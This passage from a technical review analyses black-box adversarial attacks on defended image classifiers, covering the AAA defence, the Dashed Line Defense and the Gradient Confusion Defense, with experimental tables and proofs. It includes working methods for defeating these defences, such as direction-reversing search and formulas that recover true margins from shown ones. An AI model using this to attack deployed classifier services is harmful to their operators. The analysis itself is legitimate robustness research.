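Searching upwards achieves nothing against an undefended network but removes more than half of AAA-linear's protection. It probably fails on the remaining pictures because many start in a higher interval. For example, if the true margin starts at 8, an upward search lowers it to just above 6, where the reported margin is almost 12. Crossing into the first interval would then drop the reported margin to 6 or less, so the attacker rejects that step.

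AAA-sine lost only about two points in these tests, and Chen and colleagues concluded that a defender could easily withstand adaptive attacks. The evidence was too weak to support this conclusion, because a hundred queries are only a twenty-fifth of the budget in their main tests and give an attacker little chance to change direction more than a few times. Chen's code repository for the paper, *AAA*, includes commands for running both searches against both versions, but neither search waits for progress to stall before reversing direction.

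An attacker also has to discover the defence only once for each service, however many pictures they want to alter, which weakens the double-blind argument that discovery would take too many queries and too much manual effort. The attacker could fade a photograph of a cat into one of a dog in 50 steps, querying the network at each step to read the margin. On an undefended network the margin should fall fairly steadily until the label changes, while AAA-linear would produce a sawtooth and AAA-sine a wave.

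### Reversing direction after a stall

In 2026, two groups found the same way to defeat AAA-sine, and neither paper cites the other. Dashtbani and colleagues call the attack Pendulum, and Fu and colleagues call it the reverse tactic. Both groups keep Square Attack's usual stripes and squares and change only the rule for accepting candidates. The attacker starts by accepting candidates that lower the shown margin. After a fixed number of failures in a row, the attacker switches to accepting candidates that raise it, then switches back after the next series of failures.

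The following path shows how this can work with an interval of 6.

| Stage | True margin | Shown margin |
|---|---|---|
| Starting picture | 6 | 6 |
| Search downwards until it stalls | 4.3 | 0.2 |
| Search upwards until it stalls | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| Search downwards again | below 0 | the label changes |

Ordinary Square Attack could escape the first stall only with a single change that lowered the true margin by about 4.2, whereas the reversing attack can cover the same distance in small steps. As Fu and colleagues explain, any stretch of a smooth curve can mislead a downward or an upward search, but not both. The attacker doesn't need to know the formula or the interval, which further weakens the argument about manual effort.

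The attack sometimes takes an indirect path. At a true margin of 4.3, the shown margin is at a low point, so it rises whichever way the true margin moves. The upward search may therefore go back past 6 and stall at the next peak, at a true margin of 7.7 and a shown margin of 11.8. The attacker then has to reverse direction and try again, perhaps several times. This can waste many queries, but the attacker can always reverse a wrong turn, and the attack succeeds as soon as the label changes.

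Dashtbani and colleagues tested Pendulum on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with a ResNet-18, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 and the usual limit of 10,000 queries.

| Attack on AAA-sine | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 45.80% | 115 |
| Pendulum, reversing after 5 failures | 74.88% | 2,370 |
| Pendulum, reversing after 10 failures | 81.42% | 2,946 |

In a separate test by the same group, without reversals, increasing the number of queries from 1,000 to 10,000 raised the success rate against AAA-sine only from 44.0% to 46.2%.

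The average query counts include the pictures that ordinary Square Attack already defeats. If those still take about 115 queries each, the additional pictures that the stronger Pendulum attack defeats take about 6,600 on average. At 2.40 dollars per thousand queries, such a picture would cost about 16 dollars to attack. Since 6,600 is not far below the limit of 10,000 queries, a higher limit would probably raise the success rate further.

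The number of failures before a reversal matters because random search often fails several times in a row even when it is going the right way. If one candidate in five is an improvement, the chance that the next five all fail is 33%, falling to 11% for ten and 0.6% for 23. Reversing too early loses progress, while waiting too long wastes queries at every stall. Fu and colleagues chose 23 failures because it gave the attacker the best results in their trials.

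They ran the reverse tactic against both versions of AAA on ImageNet, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. The table shows the accuracy on 1,000 pictures that each network originally labelled correctly.

| Network | Search | No defence | AAA-linear | AAA-sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | Ordinary | 1.6% | 73.4% | 52.4% |
| | Reversing | 5.9% | 22.2% | 36.8% |
| RegNet-Y | Ordinary | 3.1% | 79.9% | 61.7% |
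| | Reversing | 6.9% | 17.5% | 41.5% |
| MaxViT-T | Ordinary | 15.1% | 91.9% | 70.5% |
| | Reversing | 39.1% | 40.6% | 56.3% |

AAA-linear defends better than AAA-sine against ordinary Square Attack but worse against the reversing attack. On RegNet-Y, switching from the ordinary attack to the reversing one lowers accuracy from 79.9% to 17.5% under AAA-linear and from 61.7% to 41.5% under AAA-sine. The shapes of the two curves may explain this. AAA-linear reverses the margin everywhere, which misleads a downward search more but lets an upward search cross a whole interval without stalling. Under AAA-sine, the attacker has to change direction within every interval.

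The pattern was the same with an $\ell_2$ budget of 10 and a limit of 1,500 queries. RegNet-Y's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 27.3% with AAA-linear and from 70.7% to 51.9% with AAA-sine.

The two random acceptance rules that Fu and colleagues tried against input noise didn't help the attacker against AAA-sine either. On WideResNet-50, accepting half of all worse candidates left 55.8% accuracy, and accepting fewer of them over time (simulated annealing) left 55.9%, compared with 52.4% for ordinary Square Attack. Occasional steps in the wrong direction probably can't cross the 2.6 units of true margin over which AAA-sine reverses the slope. Annealing did work better than ordinary search against AAA-linear, leaving 61.9% accuracy instead of 73.4%.

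Even under the reversing attack, AAA-sine kept far more accuracy than the undefended networks had under ordinary Square Attack. This protection may depend on the query budget, because the stronger version of Pendulum needed 2,946 queries on average for its successful attacks, more than the 2,500 allowed here. The lowest accuracy across the four attacks was higher with input noise of 0.02 (53.1% on WideResNet-50 and 53.8% on RegNet-Y) than with AAA-sine. But on RegNet-Y, AAA-sine did better than the noise against the three attacks that don't reverse direction. Averaging repeated answers would also have weakened the noise, and none of the four attacks did this.

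The success rates from the two papers are hard to compare directly. Fu and colleagues used an interval of 6, while Dashtbani and colleagues used 4, which they took from the official code. The sine curve scales with the interval, so the jump needed to escape a stall shrinks from about 4.2 to 2.8. Dashtbani and colleagues therefore tested Pendulum against a weaker form of the defence, and on only one network. Javeri and colleagues, who later used Pendulum to test their own defence, attribute AAA's weakness to the oscillating surface it creates. Fu and colleagues concluded that the curve needs breaks, which is the idea behind their Dashed Line Defense.

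### Undoing the curve by arithmetic

An attacker who knows the interval can defeat the ideal form of AAA-linear without any reversals. The calculations that follow use only the formulas for the two curves, and no published experiment seems to have tested them. With $\alpha = 1$, reflecting a margin about the midpoint of its interval twice brings it back to where it started. The attacker can therefore recover the true margin with the defender's own formula:

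$$M = 2\left\lfloor \frac{M_{\text{shown}}}{\tau} \right\rfloor \tau + \tau - M_{\text{shown}}$$

For $\tau = 6$, shown margins of 1, 2 and 5 give true margins of 5, 4 and 1. A shown margin of 11.9 gives 12 + 6 − 11.9 = 6.1. The formula fails only at exact multiples of the interval. The attacker converts each answer this way and runs ordinary Square Attack on the results, with one query per candidate. If the defender used only the ideal curve, the attack would be as fast as against an undefended network.

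The attacker can easily find the interval, because the shown margin drops suddenly by $2\tau$ whenever the true margin falls from one interval into the next. For example, a drop from about 12 to about 0 means that the interval is 6. A different $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 doesn't hide the true margin either. It moves the shown margin closer to the midpoint, but the attacker can undo this by dividing the shown margin's distance from the midpoint by $\alpha$.

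AAA-sine resists this calculation because several true margins give the same shown margin. With an interval of 6, a shown margin of 3 can come from a true margin of about 0.6, exactly 3, or about 5.4. At 0.6 the picture is close to being misclassified, while at 5.4 it is almost a full interval away. The same ambiguity affects every shown margin between about 0.2 and 5.8, so the attacker can't recover the true margin from one answer.

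The turning points of the wave are less ambiguous. Its low points are at 0.2, 6.2, 12.2 and so on, and each corresponds to a different true margin. If a downward search stalls near 0.2, the true margin must be about 4.3. If the next upward search rises above 5.8, it has gone the wrong way, because the path towards a wrong label peaks there. The attacker can go back to the picture saved at the stall and try again instead of climbing to the next peak. An attacker who knows the formula could therefore probably avoid many of the queries that Pendulum makes after wrong turns.

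The calibration term makes these calculations less exact for real outputs. In the earlier example with two dominant classes, every true margin between about 5.04 and 6 gives the same shown margin of about 0.96, as long as the calibrated confidence is above 0.72. The attacker can't tell these margins apart by arithmetic and may still need to search blindly or reverse direction in that range. But the code is public, so an attacker can run AAA on another network and compare true and shown margins to see how far the real curve departs from the formula.

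## Does a discontinuous loss curve hold where a smooth one failed?

Fu and colleagues designed the Dashed Line Defense to withstand the reversing attack that gets past AAA. It breaks the loss curve into pieces, so an attacker can't rely on either lowering or raising the shown margin. They presented it in May 2026 at AISTATS, a peer-reviewed conference on artificial intelligence and statistics. In the abstract, they claim that it outperforms earlier defences "even under worst-case adaptive attacks".

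### Two branches in every interval

As in AAA, the defender divides the true margins into intervals of length $\tau$. Let $b$ be the bottom of the interval that contains the true margin $M$, and $u$ the distance of $M$ above it:

$$b = \left\lfloor \frac{M}{\tau} \right\rfloor \tau, \qquad u = M - b$$

Each true margin then has two possible shown values, one on an upper branch and one on a lower branch:

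$$M_{\text{upper}} = b + h\tau + (1-h)\,u$$

$$M_{\text{lower}} = b + h\tau - h\,u$$

The constant $h$, between 0 and 1, sets the height at which both branches start. The defender shows the attacker the upper value if $u/\tau$ lies in $S$, a fixed set of positions within the interval, and the lower value otherwise.

In the main tests, $\tau$ was 6 and $h$ was 0.3. $S$ consisted of bands, each 2% of the interval wide, with gaps of the same width between them, so the shown margin changes branch every 0.12 units of true margin.

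For a true margin of 8, $b$ is 6 and $u$ is 2. The upper value is 6 + 1.8 + 1.4 = 9.2, and the lower value is 6 + 1.8 − 0.6 = 7.2. The position 2/6 falls in one of the bands of $S$, so the attacker sees 9.2. To produce this margin, the defender raises only the top logit, by 1.2. This keeps the label and takes almost no computation.

As the true margin falls, the shown margin falls on the upper branch but rises on the lower branch. The following values show how this traps an ordinary search that starts at a true margin of 8.

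| True margin | Branch | Shown margin |
|---|---|---|
| 8.00 (start) | upper | 9.20 |
| 7.85 | lower | 7.25 |
| 7.70 | upper | 8.99 |
| 7.60 | lower | 7.32 |
| 8.10 | lower | 7.17 |

The attacker makes real progress by accepting the candidate at 7.85. From there, however, the better candidates at 7.70 and 7.60 look worse, and the one at 8.10 looks better. The search then drifts up towards a true margin of 12, where the lower branch approaches 6. To escape, the attacker needs a single change that lowers the true margin by almost a whole interval.

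Reversing direction doesn't solve the problem. An attacker on the lower branch who starts raising the shown margin can make progress for a while. But any candidate on the upper branch in the same interval looks better still, even if its true margin is higher. Once the attacker accepts one, only candidates with higher true margins look like further improvements.

### What the two theorems guarantee

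Fu and colleagues proved two theorems about a randomised version of the defence, which chooses the upper branch with probability $p$ on each query. They argue that the results carry over to the fixed version because the two behave alike. With a MaxViT-T network and $S$ covering half of each interval, 49.93% of the ImageNet validation images fell on the upper branch.

Both theorems need three assumptions. Every candidate must lie within some distance $r$ of the current picture. For any two permitted pictures within $r$ of each other, each class's score must differ by less than $\delta/2$, so one step changes the true margin by less than $\delta$. Finally, the starting picture must have a true margin of at least $\tau$.

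The first theorem covers an attacker who only lowers the shown margin but has unlimited queries. The chance of success is then limited by

$$P(\text{success}) \le p^{\left\lfloor \frac{\tau - \delta}{\delta} \right\rfloor}$$

In the proof, the search has to cross the interval from $\tau$ down to 0 to change the label, and each step moves it by less than $\delta$. It must therefore accept at least $\lfloor(\tau-\delta)/\delta\rfloor$ pictures in that interval before a single step can reach a wrong label. If any of these pictures lands on the lower branch, the search is trapped, so all of them must land on the upper branch, and each does so with probability at most $p$.

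The published proof has a small gap because it assumes that a lower-branch reading in any interval traps the search permanently. For example, a step from a true margin of 6.1 to 5.9 enters the next interval and lowers the shown margin from 7.77 to 5.93 or less, so the search continues. Counting only the steps in the last interval closes the gap and gives the same bound.

With $\tau = 6$, $p = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the attacker would succeed at most once in 2,048 attempts. The bound rises to one in four for $\delta = 2$, and the theorem gives no information for any $\delta$ above 3. The guarantee therefore depends on how far one step can move the margin. Fu and colleagues defend the assumption about scores by citing an existing method for verifying it, but they give no values of $r$ and $\delta$ for the networks they tested.

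Square Attack's steps are too large for the theorem. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed its $\ell_\infty$ version to shift colour values by $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the permitted range. No two permitted pictures are further apart than that in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so $r$ has to cover the whole permitted set. If that set contains an adversarial example, the margin falls from at least $\tau$ to below zero within it, which makes $\delta$ larger than $\tau$. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to any picture that the attack could defeat. It could still apply to attacks that take much smaller steps.

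The assumption about the starting margin also excludes many images. A logit margin of 6 means the top class is about 400 times as probable as the runner-up. The example with logits (5, 3, 1) has a margin of 2, so a search has to cross only a third of an interval and has fewer chances to fall into a trap.

The second theorem concerns the reversing attack. Under the same assumptions, the expected number of changes of direction is at least

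$$2\left\lfloor \frac{\tau - 2\delta}{\delta} \right\rfloor p\,(1-p)$$

Two consecutive accepted pictures land on different branches with probability $2p(1-p)$, and each change of branch forces the attacker to reverse. Adding up these probabilities over the steps in the last interval gives the bound.

This is a weak guarantee because it limits the attacker's speed but not the success rate. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $p = 0.5$, the expected number of reversals is at least 5, or 115 queries if the attacker waits for 23 failures before each reversal, as in the experiments. Even with $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is 29 reversals, or 667 queries out of a budget of 2,500. The proof assumes that no candidate raises the true margin, but most random changes do, so a real attacker should need many more reversals. The case for the defence against this attack therefore depends on the experiments.

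### Four versions of Square Attack

Fu and colleagues tested the defence on ImageNet with the same networks, images and budgets used to test AAA ($\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.05 and 2,500 queries). They ran the ordinary and reversing searches, plus two that sometimes accept a worse candidate to escape traps.

The exploring version accepts half of all worse candidates. In the version with simulated annealing, the attacker accepts a candidate that raises the shown margin by $\Delta$ with probability

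$$P(\text{accept}) = e^{-\Delta/T}$$

The temperature $T$ starts at 25 and falls by 0.3% after each step. If the attacker rejects 20 candidates in a row, $T$ returns to 25. Fu and colleagues say they chose these settings by experiment to favour the attacker.

The table compares accuracy under each attack with and without the fixed version of the defence.

| Network | Search | No defence | Dashed Line Defense | Gain in points |
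|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | Ordinary | 1.6% | 72.3% | 70.7 |
| | Exploring | 36.4% | 64.8% | 28.4 |
| | Annealing | 58.1% | 60.9% | 2.8 |
| | Reversing | 5.9% | 71.9% | 66.0 |
| RegNet-Y | Ordinary | 3.1% | 76.4% | 73.3 |
| | Exploring | 32.4% | 69.4% | 37.0 |
| | Annealing | 61.5% | 66.3% | 4.8 |
| | Reversing | 6.9% | 77.7% | 70.8 |
| MaxViT-T | Ordinary | 15.1% | 91.0% | 75.9 |
| | Exploring | 56.7% | 84.2% | 27.5 |
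| | Annealing | 78.0% | 81.4% | 3.4 |
| | Reversing | 39.1% | 90.9% | 51.8 |

The defence withstands the attack that defeated AAA. Reversing direction barely helped the attacker on any of the three networks, and on RegNet-Y accuracy was slightly higher than under the ordinary attack.

Annealing did the most damage to the defended networks, and Fu and colleagues report those results as the worst case. But annealing is a weak attack. It left the undefended WideResNet-50 with 58.1% accuracy, while the ordinary search left it with 1.6%. Annealing still succeeded on 39.1% of the pictures with the defence, compared with 41.9% without it. Sampling error alone is about 1.5 points for each of these two rates, and Fu and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

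The temperature probably explains both results. At the start, the attacker accepts 98% of candidates that raise the shown margin by 0.5. Without a reset, it still accepts 91% of them after 500 steps and 67% after 1,000. For much of the query budget, the scores therefore have little effect on the search, which moves among random patterns of stripes and squares. It changes the label mainly by luck, which a defence that only alters scores can't prevent.

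The results for the other defences fit this explanation. Under annealing, the WideResNet-50's accuracy was between 55.9% and 61.9% with every defence in the published comparison, and also with no defence. The 60.9% figure mostly measures how many pictures are still classified correctly after a nearly blind search. It may be close to the best result that any label-preserving defence could achieve against that search, but it doesn't show how well the Dashed Line Defense would resist a strong attack designed for it.

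In a second test, Fu and colleagues used an $\ell_2$ budget of 10 and 1,500 queries. The defence had no measurable effect against the attack with annealing. In that case, accuracy with and without the defence was 70.6% and 69.8% on WideResNet-50, 75.1% and 74.0% on RegNet-Y, and 81.5% and 81.6% on MaxViT-T. The defence helped a great deal against the ordinary attack, for example raising WideResNet-50's accuracy from 8.1% to 85.9%.

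### Is the reported worst case an equilibrium?

Fu and colleagues describe the contest as a game in which the attacker chooses a search and the defender chooses a defence. They identify the worst-case accuracy of the Dashed Line Defense as the Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side could gain by changing only its own.

Their figures don't quite support this claim. On the WideResNet-50, the best attack against the fixed version of the defence is annealing, which leaves 60.9% accuracy. But AAA-linear would be a better defence against annealing, keeping 61.9%. The same is true on RegNet-Y (68.5% versus 66.3%) and MaxViT-T (82.2% versus 81.4%). These differences are small enough to be due to chance, so a larger test might still support the claim.

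However, the Dashed Line Defense had the highest worst-case accuracy of the tested defences across the four searches. The table compares its fixed version with the better variant of each of the other two methods, input noise and AAA.

| Network | Dashed Line Defense | Input noise, 0.02 | AAA-sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 60.9% | 53.1% | 36.8% |
| RegNet-Y | 66.3% | 53.8% | 41.5% |
| MaxViT-T | 81.4% | 73.0% | 56.3% |

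An equilibrium also depends on which moves the players have. All four searches treat the shown margin as the true one and differ only in which candidates they accept. A more effective fifth search would change the outcome of the game, however well the defence does against the first four.

An attacker could also run the ordinary search on every picture and then use annealing on those that survive. A picture would have to withstand both, so accuracy could be no higher than the 60.9% for annealing alone. Fu and colleagues don't report how many pictures survived all four searches.

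### Changing the width of the bands and intervals

Fu and colleagues also varied the share of each interval that $S$ covers, the spacing of the bands and the interval length. They increased the $\ell_\infty$ budget to 0.07 to make the differences easier to see.

The share on the upper branch was varied from 0.5% to 99%, with the spacing fixed at 4% of the interval. The defence weakened against ordinary search only when this share exceeded 90%, because the shown margin then nearly always falls with the true margin. The reversing attack was effective only below 1.5%, because the curve is then almost all lower branch and closely resembles AAA-linear.

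The theorems imply the same compromise. The first bound favours a small $p$, which makes an ordinary search unlikely to stay on the upper branch, while the second favours $p = 0.5$, which maximises the expected number of reversals. Fu and colleagues recommend a share of 50% as a safe default.

They then kept the share at 50% and varied the spacing from 1% of the interval to the full interval. Wider bands helped slightly against the ordinary attack but made the reversing attack much stronger, because they leave long unbroken stretches that a search can follow. At moderate widths, the reversing attack was still weaker than annealing.

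Longer intervals strengthened the defence, especially at a budget of 0.1, without any sudden drop, but they distort the scores more. Neither the share nor the spacing made much difference under annealing, which is expected because that search makes little use of the scores.

### Recovering the true margin from one answer

The defence depends on the attacker being unable to tell which branch a reading comes from. A simple check using Fu and colleagues' formulas indicates that the attacker can tell. They did not publish this check, and they say that the attacker cannot.

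As $u$ goes from 0 to $\tau$ within an interval, the shown margin rises from $b + h\tau$ to $b + \tau$ on the upper branch and falls from $b + h\tau$ to $b$ on the lower branch. The two ranges meet only at $b + h\tau$, where $u$ is 0. In the interval from 6 to 12, every shown margin above 7.8 comes from the upper branch and every one below 7.8 from the lower branch.

An attacker who knows $\tau$ and $h$ can therefore identify the branch and solve the matching formula for the true margin. With $b = \lfloor M_{\text{shown}}/\tau \rfloor \tau$ and $v = M_{\text{shown}} - b$,

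$$M = \begin{cases} b + \dfrac{v - h\tau}{1-h} & \text{if } v \ge h\tau \\[2ex] b + \dfrac{h\tau - v}{h} & \text{if } v < h\tau \end{cases}$$

A shown margin of 9.2 gives $b = 6$ and $v = 3.2$. Because $v$ is above 1.8, the true margin is 6 + 1.4/0.7 = 8. A shown margin of 7.2 gives $v = 1.2$, which is below 1.8, so the true margin is 6 + 0.6/0.3 = 8. The attacker can recover the true margin from either shown margin alone.

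The attacker can then run ordinary Square Attack on the recovered margins, with one query per candidate. Apart from rounding, each comparison gives the same result as it would against the undefended network. The WideResNet-50's accuracy should therefore fall from 72.3% to about 1.6%, as it does without a defence. This prediction follows from the formulas alone, and no published experiment seems to have tested it.

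The calculation is more reliable here than for AAA because the Dashed Line Defense changes only the top logit and reproduces its curve exactly, while AAA's calibration term makes its actual output deviate from the ideal curve. The inversion does not use the set $S$, so keeping $S$ secret does not help the defender.

The weakness arises because, within an interval, no lower-branch value ever exceeds an upper-branch value, a property that Fu and colleagues list as a strength. This property makes the trap work, because a candidate on the lower branch always beats a current picture on the upper one. But it also separates the two ranges, so the attacker can tell them apart.

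Keeping $\tau$ and $h$ secret would only delay the attacker. The code is public, so the default values are an obvious first guess. The values can also be worked out from the shown margin, because both branches approach $h\tau$ as the true margin approaches zero. An attacker who gradually fades one photograph into another would see a margin of about 1.8 just before the label changes, whereas an undefended network would show a margin close to 0. The branches meet again at 7.8 and 13.8, which gives the interval length of 6. The attacker can check the values by using them to recover the true margin at each step of the fade. Wrong values leave jumps in what should be a smooth change.

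An attacker could also estimate the gradient, even without knowing the two constants. The answers contain no noise, so the attacker can use probes small enough to stay within one band. The measured slope is then 0.7 times the true slope on the upper branch and −0.3 times the true slope on the lower branch. Both estimates lie along the correct line, so only the sign is uncertain. Comparing estimates from two neighbouring bands would settle the sign, because the estimate from the upper branch is more than twice as long. Fu and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

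A defender could try to repair the curve by letting the branches overlap, so that some shown margins could come from two different true margins. Some lower-branch values would then exceed upper-branch values in the same interval, and the trap would catch fewer searches. The definition also allows $h = 0$, which maps the whole lower branch to the bottom of the interval, so the attacker can't recover the true margin from those readings. But the upper branch then shows the true margin unchanged, so the attacker could discard every reading that is an exact multiple of $\tau$ and would need roughly twice as many queries.

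### Choosing the branch at random

The randomised version gave nearly the same results as the fixed one in the experiments. On the WideResNet-50, for example, it kept 70.2% accuracy under the ordinary attack and 61.3% under annealing. Fu and colleagues still advise against it because the attacker can repeat a query until both answers appear. The larger answer comes from the upper branch, which always rises with the true margin, so the attacker can search for pictures that lower that answer.

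They put the expected number of queries for this at $1 + 1/(p(1-p))$, which is 5 for $p = 0.5$. The correct value is 3. The first query reveals one branch. If it was the upper one, the attacker needs $1/(1-p)$ further queries on average to see the lower one, and in the opposite case $1/p$. The expected total is

$$1 + \frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1-p}{p} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

The randomised version is therefore even easier to defeat by repeating a query than Fu and colleagues thought. An attacker can also learn more from the two answers than they mention, because the answers differ by exactly $u$, the height of the true margin above the bottom of its interval. For a true margin of 8, the difference is 9.2 − 7.2 = 2. In the lowest interval, the difference is the true margin itself, so the attacker can calculate it without knowing $\tau$ or $h$. An attacker who knows both constants can recover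 the true margin from a single answer, so the random choice adds no protection.

Neither of the two later papers from 2026 tests the Dashed Line Defense. Dashtbani and colleagues aimed their direction-reversing attack only at AAA-sine, and Javeri and colleagues compared their method with five other defences. No reply, replication or published attack on the Dashed Line Defense seems to have appeared by October 2026.

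## Can a defence control the gradient that the attacker infers?

AAA and the Dashed Line Defense replace one number, the margin, with another. In their ideal form, the gradient that an attacker infers is the true gradient times some factor, so it points either the right way or exactly the wrong way. An attacker can correct a reversal by moving the opposite way. Three other defences use the network's own gradients to compute a misleading answer for each query, so they can also make the inferred gradient point in other directions. Of these three, only the Gradient Confusion Defense (Javeri and colleagues, 2026) is designed to choose the false direction for each image.

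### Computing a false slope

The defence starts from the Jacobian $J(x)$, a table of how strongly each colour value of the picture affects each logit. Column $k$ is the gradient of class $k$'s logit, $z_k$. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph and 1,000 classes, the table has 150,528 rows and 1,000 columns.

Javeri and colleagues compute the margin from probabilities. With $M$ for the true margin, $\tilde M$ for the shown one, and $p$ and $\tilde p$ for the matching probabilities, the defender looks for the answer that solves

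$$\min_{\tilde p}\ \langle \nabla M(x), \nabla \tilde M(x)\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \tilde p - p\rVert_1 \le \xi$$

The inner product is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when they oppose each other. The limit $\xi$, set to 0.5, caps the sum of the changes to all the probabilities. (On ImageNet the average change came to 0.58, above the limit, perhaps because the defender adjusts the probabilities again after the optimisation.)

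Solving this exactly is circular. The slope of the shown margin depends on the answers that the defender would give for neighbouring pictures, and each of those answers comes from its own optimisation. Javeri and colleagues therefore assume that the defended logits change from one picture to its neighbours just as the original logits do. If class 1 is the predicted class and class 2 the runner-up, the inferred gradient becomes $J\,g(\tilde p)$, where $g$ lists how the shown margin responds to each logit:

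$$g_1 = \tilde p_1(1-\tilde M), \qquad g_2 = -\tilde p_2(1+\tilde M), \qquad g_k = -\tilde p_k \tilde M \ \text{ for every other class}$$

Ideally, $g(\tilde p)$ would equal $-J^{\top}J\,g(p)$, which would make the inferred gradient oppose the true one. A numerical solver searches for probabilities that bring $g(\tilde p)$ as close to this direction as the distortion limit allows, and the defender then rescales them to add up to 1. On ImageNet, to save time, the solver changes the probabilities of only 20 classes, those with the ten highest and ten lowest values in the ideal $g(\tilde p)$.

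Occasionally the solver gives the highest score to a class other than the one the network predicted. The defender then swaps the scores of those two classes. For example, if the network predicts "cat" but the solver returns 0.35 for "cat" and 0.40 for "dog", the customer sees 0.40 for "cat" and 0.35 for "dog".

The justification for the approximation is weak. It relies on the distortion limit keeping the defended output close to the original, but two curves that are close in height can have very different slopes. Adding $0.01\sin(1000M)$ to a margin $M$ changes it by at most 0.01 but changes its slope by up to 10.

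### How far can the gradient turn?

Rearranging the formula for $g$ shows what the defence can achieve if the approximation holds. (Javeri and colleagues do not make this calculation.) The inferred gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the top class's leads over its rivals:

$$J\,g(\tilde p) = \sum_{k \neq 1} w_k\,\nabla(z_1 - z_k), \qquad w_2 = \tilde p_2(1+\tilde M), \qquad w_k = \tilde p_k\tilde M$$

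None of the weights can be negative while class 1 has the highest score. An attacker who follows the inferred gradient therefore reduces class 1's lead over some mixture of rival classes, though perhaps the wrong mixture.

Suppose a model's logits are (5, 3, 1), which give the probabilities (0.867, 0.117, 0.016), and the three logit gradients are perpendicular and equally long. The defender could make the third class look like the closest rival by returning (0.867, 0.017, 0.116), a total change of 0.2. The attacker's gradient would then be about 54° away from the true one, but it would still lead towards a wrong label, and an untargeted attacker accepts any wrong label.

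For these gradients, the exact optimum is instead (1, 0, 0), which keeps the label, stays within the distortion limit with a total change of 0.27, and leaves the attacker with no slope. The inner product depends on the length of the shown gradient as well as its direction, so the defence can achieve its aim by flattening the scores. With two classes, flattening is the only option, because there is only one lead to show.

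### Do the theorems show that the attacker slows down?

Both theorems describe a defender who answers each query truthfully with probability $q$ and falsely otherwise. The real defence corresponds to $q = 0$.

The first covers gradient estimation over $T$ steps. With $g_t$ and $\tilde g_t$ for the true and false gradients at step $t$, each averaged over the attacker's probes, it gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\lVert g_t\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{C(q)}{q\sqrt T} \;-\; \frac{1-q}{q}\,\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\langle g_t, \tilde g_t\rangle$$

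where $C(q)$ collects constants such as the number of input values and the perturbation budget. Javeri and colleagues argue that the defender should make the inner product strongly negative and bring $q$ close to zero, since the right side can then grow without limit.

The argument has the same flaw that Fu and colleagues found in the theory of input noise, because a higher upper limit doesn't show that the attack takes longer.

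At $q = 0$ the formula divides by zero and says nothing about the true gradient. The version before the division still holds, and it reduces to

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\langle g_t,\tilde g_t\rangle \;\le\; \frac{C(0)}{\sqrt T}$$

If the angle between the two gradients never exceeds 50°, each inner product is at least 0.64 times the product of the gradients' lengths. The theorem then implies that the product of the lengths shrinks towards zero on average as the attack goes on, so the attacker keeps making progress until either the true margin or the shown one is nearly flat. The same conclusion holds for any fixed limit below 90°.

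The second theorem is of the kind a defender needs, because it gives a lower limit on the attacker's errors. For a random Gaussian step of size $\mu$, and with $\theta$ for the angle between the true and false gradients,

$$P(\text{wrong sign}) \ge (1-q)^2\left[\frac{\theta}{\pi} - \frac{\mu d}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\left(\frac{L'}{\lVert\nabla M\rVert} + \frac{\tilde L'}{\lVert\nabla\tilde M\rVert}\right)\right]$$

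Here $d$ is the number of input values, and $L'$ and $\tilde L'$ bound how fast the two gradients can change. The first term comes from the case where both margins are linear. A random step then changes them in opposite directions exactly when it falls between the two planes perpendicular to the gradients, which happens with probability $\theta/\pi$.

The correction is large for real images. With $\mu = 0.001$ on ImageNet, the factor in front of the last bracket is about 60. For an angle of 50°, the theorem is then informative only if the sum in that bracket is below about 0.005, so both gradients would have to be almost constant. The ResNets in the experiments also have kinks where the gradient jumps, so no finite $L'$ exists. The term $\theta/\pi$ is a reasonable estimate for small steps, but the theorem does not guarantee it for these networks.

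### What the measured angles imply

On ten ImageNet pictures, Javeri and colleagues found angles from 24.5° to 84.4°, many of them near 50°. On ten CIFAR-10 pictures, the average angle stayed between 25° and 28° over 100 steps. The defence was designed to oppose the true gradient, which would mean angles above 90°, but all the reported angles were smaller.

At 50°, the attacker misjudges about 28% of small random steps, and at 25° to 28° about 14 to 16%. These error rates are modest, since NES almost never failed against input noise that should cause errors on about 30% of steps. Unlike errors from noise, however, these remain when the attacker repeats the query.

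Following the inferred gradient still works even when it is inaccurate. A small step at 50° to the best direction lowers the true margin at 64% of the fastest possible rate, and a step at 26° lowers it at 90% of that rate. The one-step attack by Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry worked on most pictures, even though its pattern of signs was about 78° away from the correct one.

So the angles alone cannot explain why the Gradient Confusion Defense protects a network. AAA's measured angles were close to 0° on ImageNet and settled at about 8° to 10° on CIFAR-10, yet it stopped Square Attack more often than the Gradient Confusion Defense on one of the two ImageNet networks, a transformer. AAA stops a search by reversing the slope in a few places, which barely changes the average angle. The Gradient Confusion Defense could likewise trap a search through flat stretches in the scores it shows, or through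 jumps between its solver's answers for neighbouring pictures. Javeri and colleagues also caution that the angles do not establish what causes the protection.

### Results at 1,000 queries

The main tests used 1,000 images per dataset and at most 1,000 queries per image, with the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05. The table gives success rates for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ViT-B/16 transformer on ImageNet.

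| Attack | CIFAR-10: no defence | Random Logit Scaling | AAA-sine | Gradient Confusion | ViT-B/16: AAA-sine | Gradient Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, $\ell_\infty$ | 99.38% | 47.31% | 43.41% | 30.71% | 26.74% | 33.83% |
| SignHunter, $\ell_\infty$ | 98.97% | 21.06% | 32.09% | 14.53% | 15.1% | 21.44% |
| Bandits, $\ell_\infty$ | 98.03% | 25.11% | 38.08% | 28.12% | 22.28% | 21.94% |
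| Square, $\ell_2$ | 87.76% | 12.76% | 9.77% | 4.15% | 10.9% | 12.38% |
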